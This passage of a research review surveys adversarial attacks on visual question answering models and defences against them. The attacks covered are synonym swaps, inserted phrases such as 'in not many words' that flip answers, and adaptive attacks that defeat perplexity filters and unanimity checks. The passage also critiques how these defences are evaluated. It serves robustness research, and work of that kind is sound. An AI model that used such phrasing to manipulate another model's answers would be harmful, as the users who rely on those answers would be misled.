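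Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) add text to the question in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*. They attacked models that explain their answers, replacing words in the question with near-synonyms and requiring the new question to score 0.8 or higher on an automatic similarity check. For a photograph of people in costume, the model answered "no" to "Is this at an invitational?" and explained that there were no people in the picture.

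The attack made the explanations less similar to those written by people. Compared with a simpler attack that only makes a noun plural, it lowered BLEU-2, a measure of overlap in word pairs, by 4% on one dataset, and METEOR, a more flexible measure of overlap, by 1.9% on another. Both metrics measure the explanations, so these drops aren't comparable with the losses in accuracy from added phrases.

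For the defence, GPT-4o writes a short statement of relevant knowledge, which goes after the question. Yeh and colleagues then fine-tune the model on questions with such statements until its accuracy returns to the original level. They report that this made the explanations more consistent on both datasets. In the example, GPT-4o wrote that events are organized gatherings of people, and the model answered "yes" because people were dressed up.

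That statement explains the word "event", which appears only in the original question. In discussing the method's limits, Yeh and colleagues also say that knowledge from the original question about a "dress" helps with the attacked one about a "gown". A deployed system would receive only the attacked question. If the knowledge in the experiments generally came from the original question, the defence had information it wouldn't have in use, and the results are too favourable.

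The added knowledge can also be useless. For the question about the dress, GPT-4o once produced a remark about the dress whose colours people famously disagreed about in 2015. The experiments with Wikipedia text showed that such irrelevant sentences can themselves change answers. The method also does little against content-free phrases such as "in not many words", which no outside knowledge would clarify.

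### Asking more than once

A system can check a model's output by asking the same question several times and trusting the answer only if the replies agree. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) uses the simplest version of this to measure uncertainty, sampling several answers to the same prompt and computing the share that match the most common one. This requires no access to the model's probabilities. But the added phrase is in the prompt every time, so if "in not many words" reliably makes a model answer "1", all the samples will agree.

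The wording of the question therefore has to vary. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) use a small model to write new questions from the picture and the large model's first answer. The large model answers up to five of them, and the more often it repeats its first answer, the more reliable that answer should be. The small model never receives the original question, so a phrase added to that question can't get into the new ones.

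This also means that the check can miss the errors that the best-known attack phrases cause. Suppose a phrase makes the model answer "1" to a question about the colour of a fruit. The small model, given the picture and "1", would probably write "how many fruits are there?", since it wrote "how many people are in the picture?" when given a picture of surfers and the answer "1". The large model would answer "1" again, and the system would accept that answer.

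Khan and Fu tested whether agreement among replies identifies right answers, but they did not test added phrases. One of their datasets was OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. With an allowed error rate of 20%, the model BLIP could answer 25% of questions without the agreement check and 44% when all five replies had to agree.

However, the 44% is a share of only the questions that passed the check, which were about 40% of the total. The next table converts the figures to shares of all questions. It assumes the remaining questions are spread evenly over the lower levels of agreement, which is roughly what Khan and Fu report.

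| Replies that must agree | Questions that pass | Answered at 20% error, of those that pass | Answered, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| At least one | about 88% | 30% | about 26% |
| All five | about 40% | 44% | about 18% |

Requiring full agreement thus left the user with fewer answers than relying on the model's confidence alone. The check is more useful when the model's confidence isn't available, but agreement alone is weak evidence that an answer is right. Between 40% and 45% of BLIP's unanimous answers on OK-VQA were wrong. On the questions people had written to fool another model, requiring all five to agree hardly helped, even among the questions that passed. At a 40% error rate, BLIP could answer 53% of those questions, compared with 51% without the check.

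The most obvious drawback is the number of model calls. Using five rewordings takes six calls to the large model, in addition to writing the rewordings, and a blind user has to wait for all the calls unless they run in parallel.

The other drawback is needless abstention, which occurs even without an attack. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested eight wordings of a question about an object's colour, with 100 examples per model. Across its three main models, all eight answers agreed for 81.7% of the examples on average. A system that required all eight to agree would have declined to answer the other 18.3% of these simple questions. Under such a rule, a single poor wording can block many answers. InternVL-26B, a larger model, followed the picture in only 55% to 57% of cases when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", but in more than 76% with other wordings.

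The rewordings should also keep the same answer format. *Tinted Frames* (2026) took open-ended questions that a model had answered correctly and turned them into yes/no or multiple-choice questions. On GQA, three open models each lost more than 15% of their correct answers after this change.

An attacker can exploit a rule that requires unanimity. If a phrase changes only the answer to the original question, the replies disagree and the system abstains. The defence has then replaced a wrong answer with a needless abstention, which doesn't help if the attacker wanted to make the app useless. The rule also can't restore answers when the phrase itself makes the model abstain, as it did in Halbe's experiment.

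A majority vote avoids the veto because rewordings that leave out the added phrase outvote the original question. The wrong answer may still win if the rewordings keep the phrase, so the vote depends on the same rewriting step as the input-side defence. Voting could make that step more dependable. If each rewriting failed to remove the phrase 10% of the time and the failures were independent, three or more of five would fail in only 0.9% of cases. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because a rewriter that misses a phrase once will probably miss it again.

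Disagreement can also mean that the question has two good answers, as when annotators gave both "table" and "headphone" for one photograph. Cheng and Ruan built a system that proposes three answers, outlines the region of the picture each refers to, and checks whether the outlines overlap. An app could use this to offer both answers instead of abstaining. On photographs from blind users, the system scored an F1 of 79.8% at recognizing questions whose answers all refer to one region, compared with 77.2% for the best earlier system. Cheng and Ruan did not test it on questions with added phrases.

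### What a convincing test needs

The test phrases must be new to the defended model. If a developer trains and tests on "tell me", the model may only have memorized those two words. The test phrases should also differ from the training phrases in wording and structure, because "please tell me" would be little harder than "tell me".

A defence should be tested against an attacker who knows about it and can adapt to it. The perplexity filter looked strong until the attacker repeated the prompt. To adapt to a retrained model, the attacker would recompute the attributions, since the influential words may have changed, and use the new attributions to write new phrases.

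A test must also report accuracy on unchanged questions, because a defence acts on every question and most questions contain no attack. A table that listed only the attack's success rate would not show the 27-point loss in the MiniGPT-4 trial.

An evaluation of a defence must count both the times the model abstains on a question that can be answered from the picture and the times it answers one that can't. A model that always says "unanswerable" is perfectly stable, whatever phrase is added to the question. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2025) partly guards against this by combining correctness and consistency in a harmonic mean, but that score doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

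The next table applies these requirements to the published defences.

| Defence | New test questions or attacks | Attacker adapts | Accuracy without attack | Both abstention errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle consistency, contrastive loss | Yes, human rewordings | No | Yes | No |
| MANGO | Yes, human rewordings | No | Yes | No |
| Retraining in *Adversarial VQA* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning of MiniGPT-4 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | No |
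| Perplexity filter | Yes | Yes | Not measured | No |
| Outside knowledge | Yes, synonym swaps | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement over rewordings | Yes | No | Yes | Only needless abstention |

No defence meets all four requirements. The retraining in *Adversarial VQA* comes closest, because people attacked each retrained model afresh and could respond to its answers, but it largely failed. The tests of Rep2Act and instruction-preserving decoding cover both kinds of abstention error but no added phrases. None of the defences in the table has been tested against the content-free phrases of 2018 and 2020, so it isn't yet known how much any of them would help against "answer this for me".
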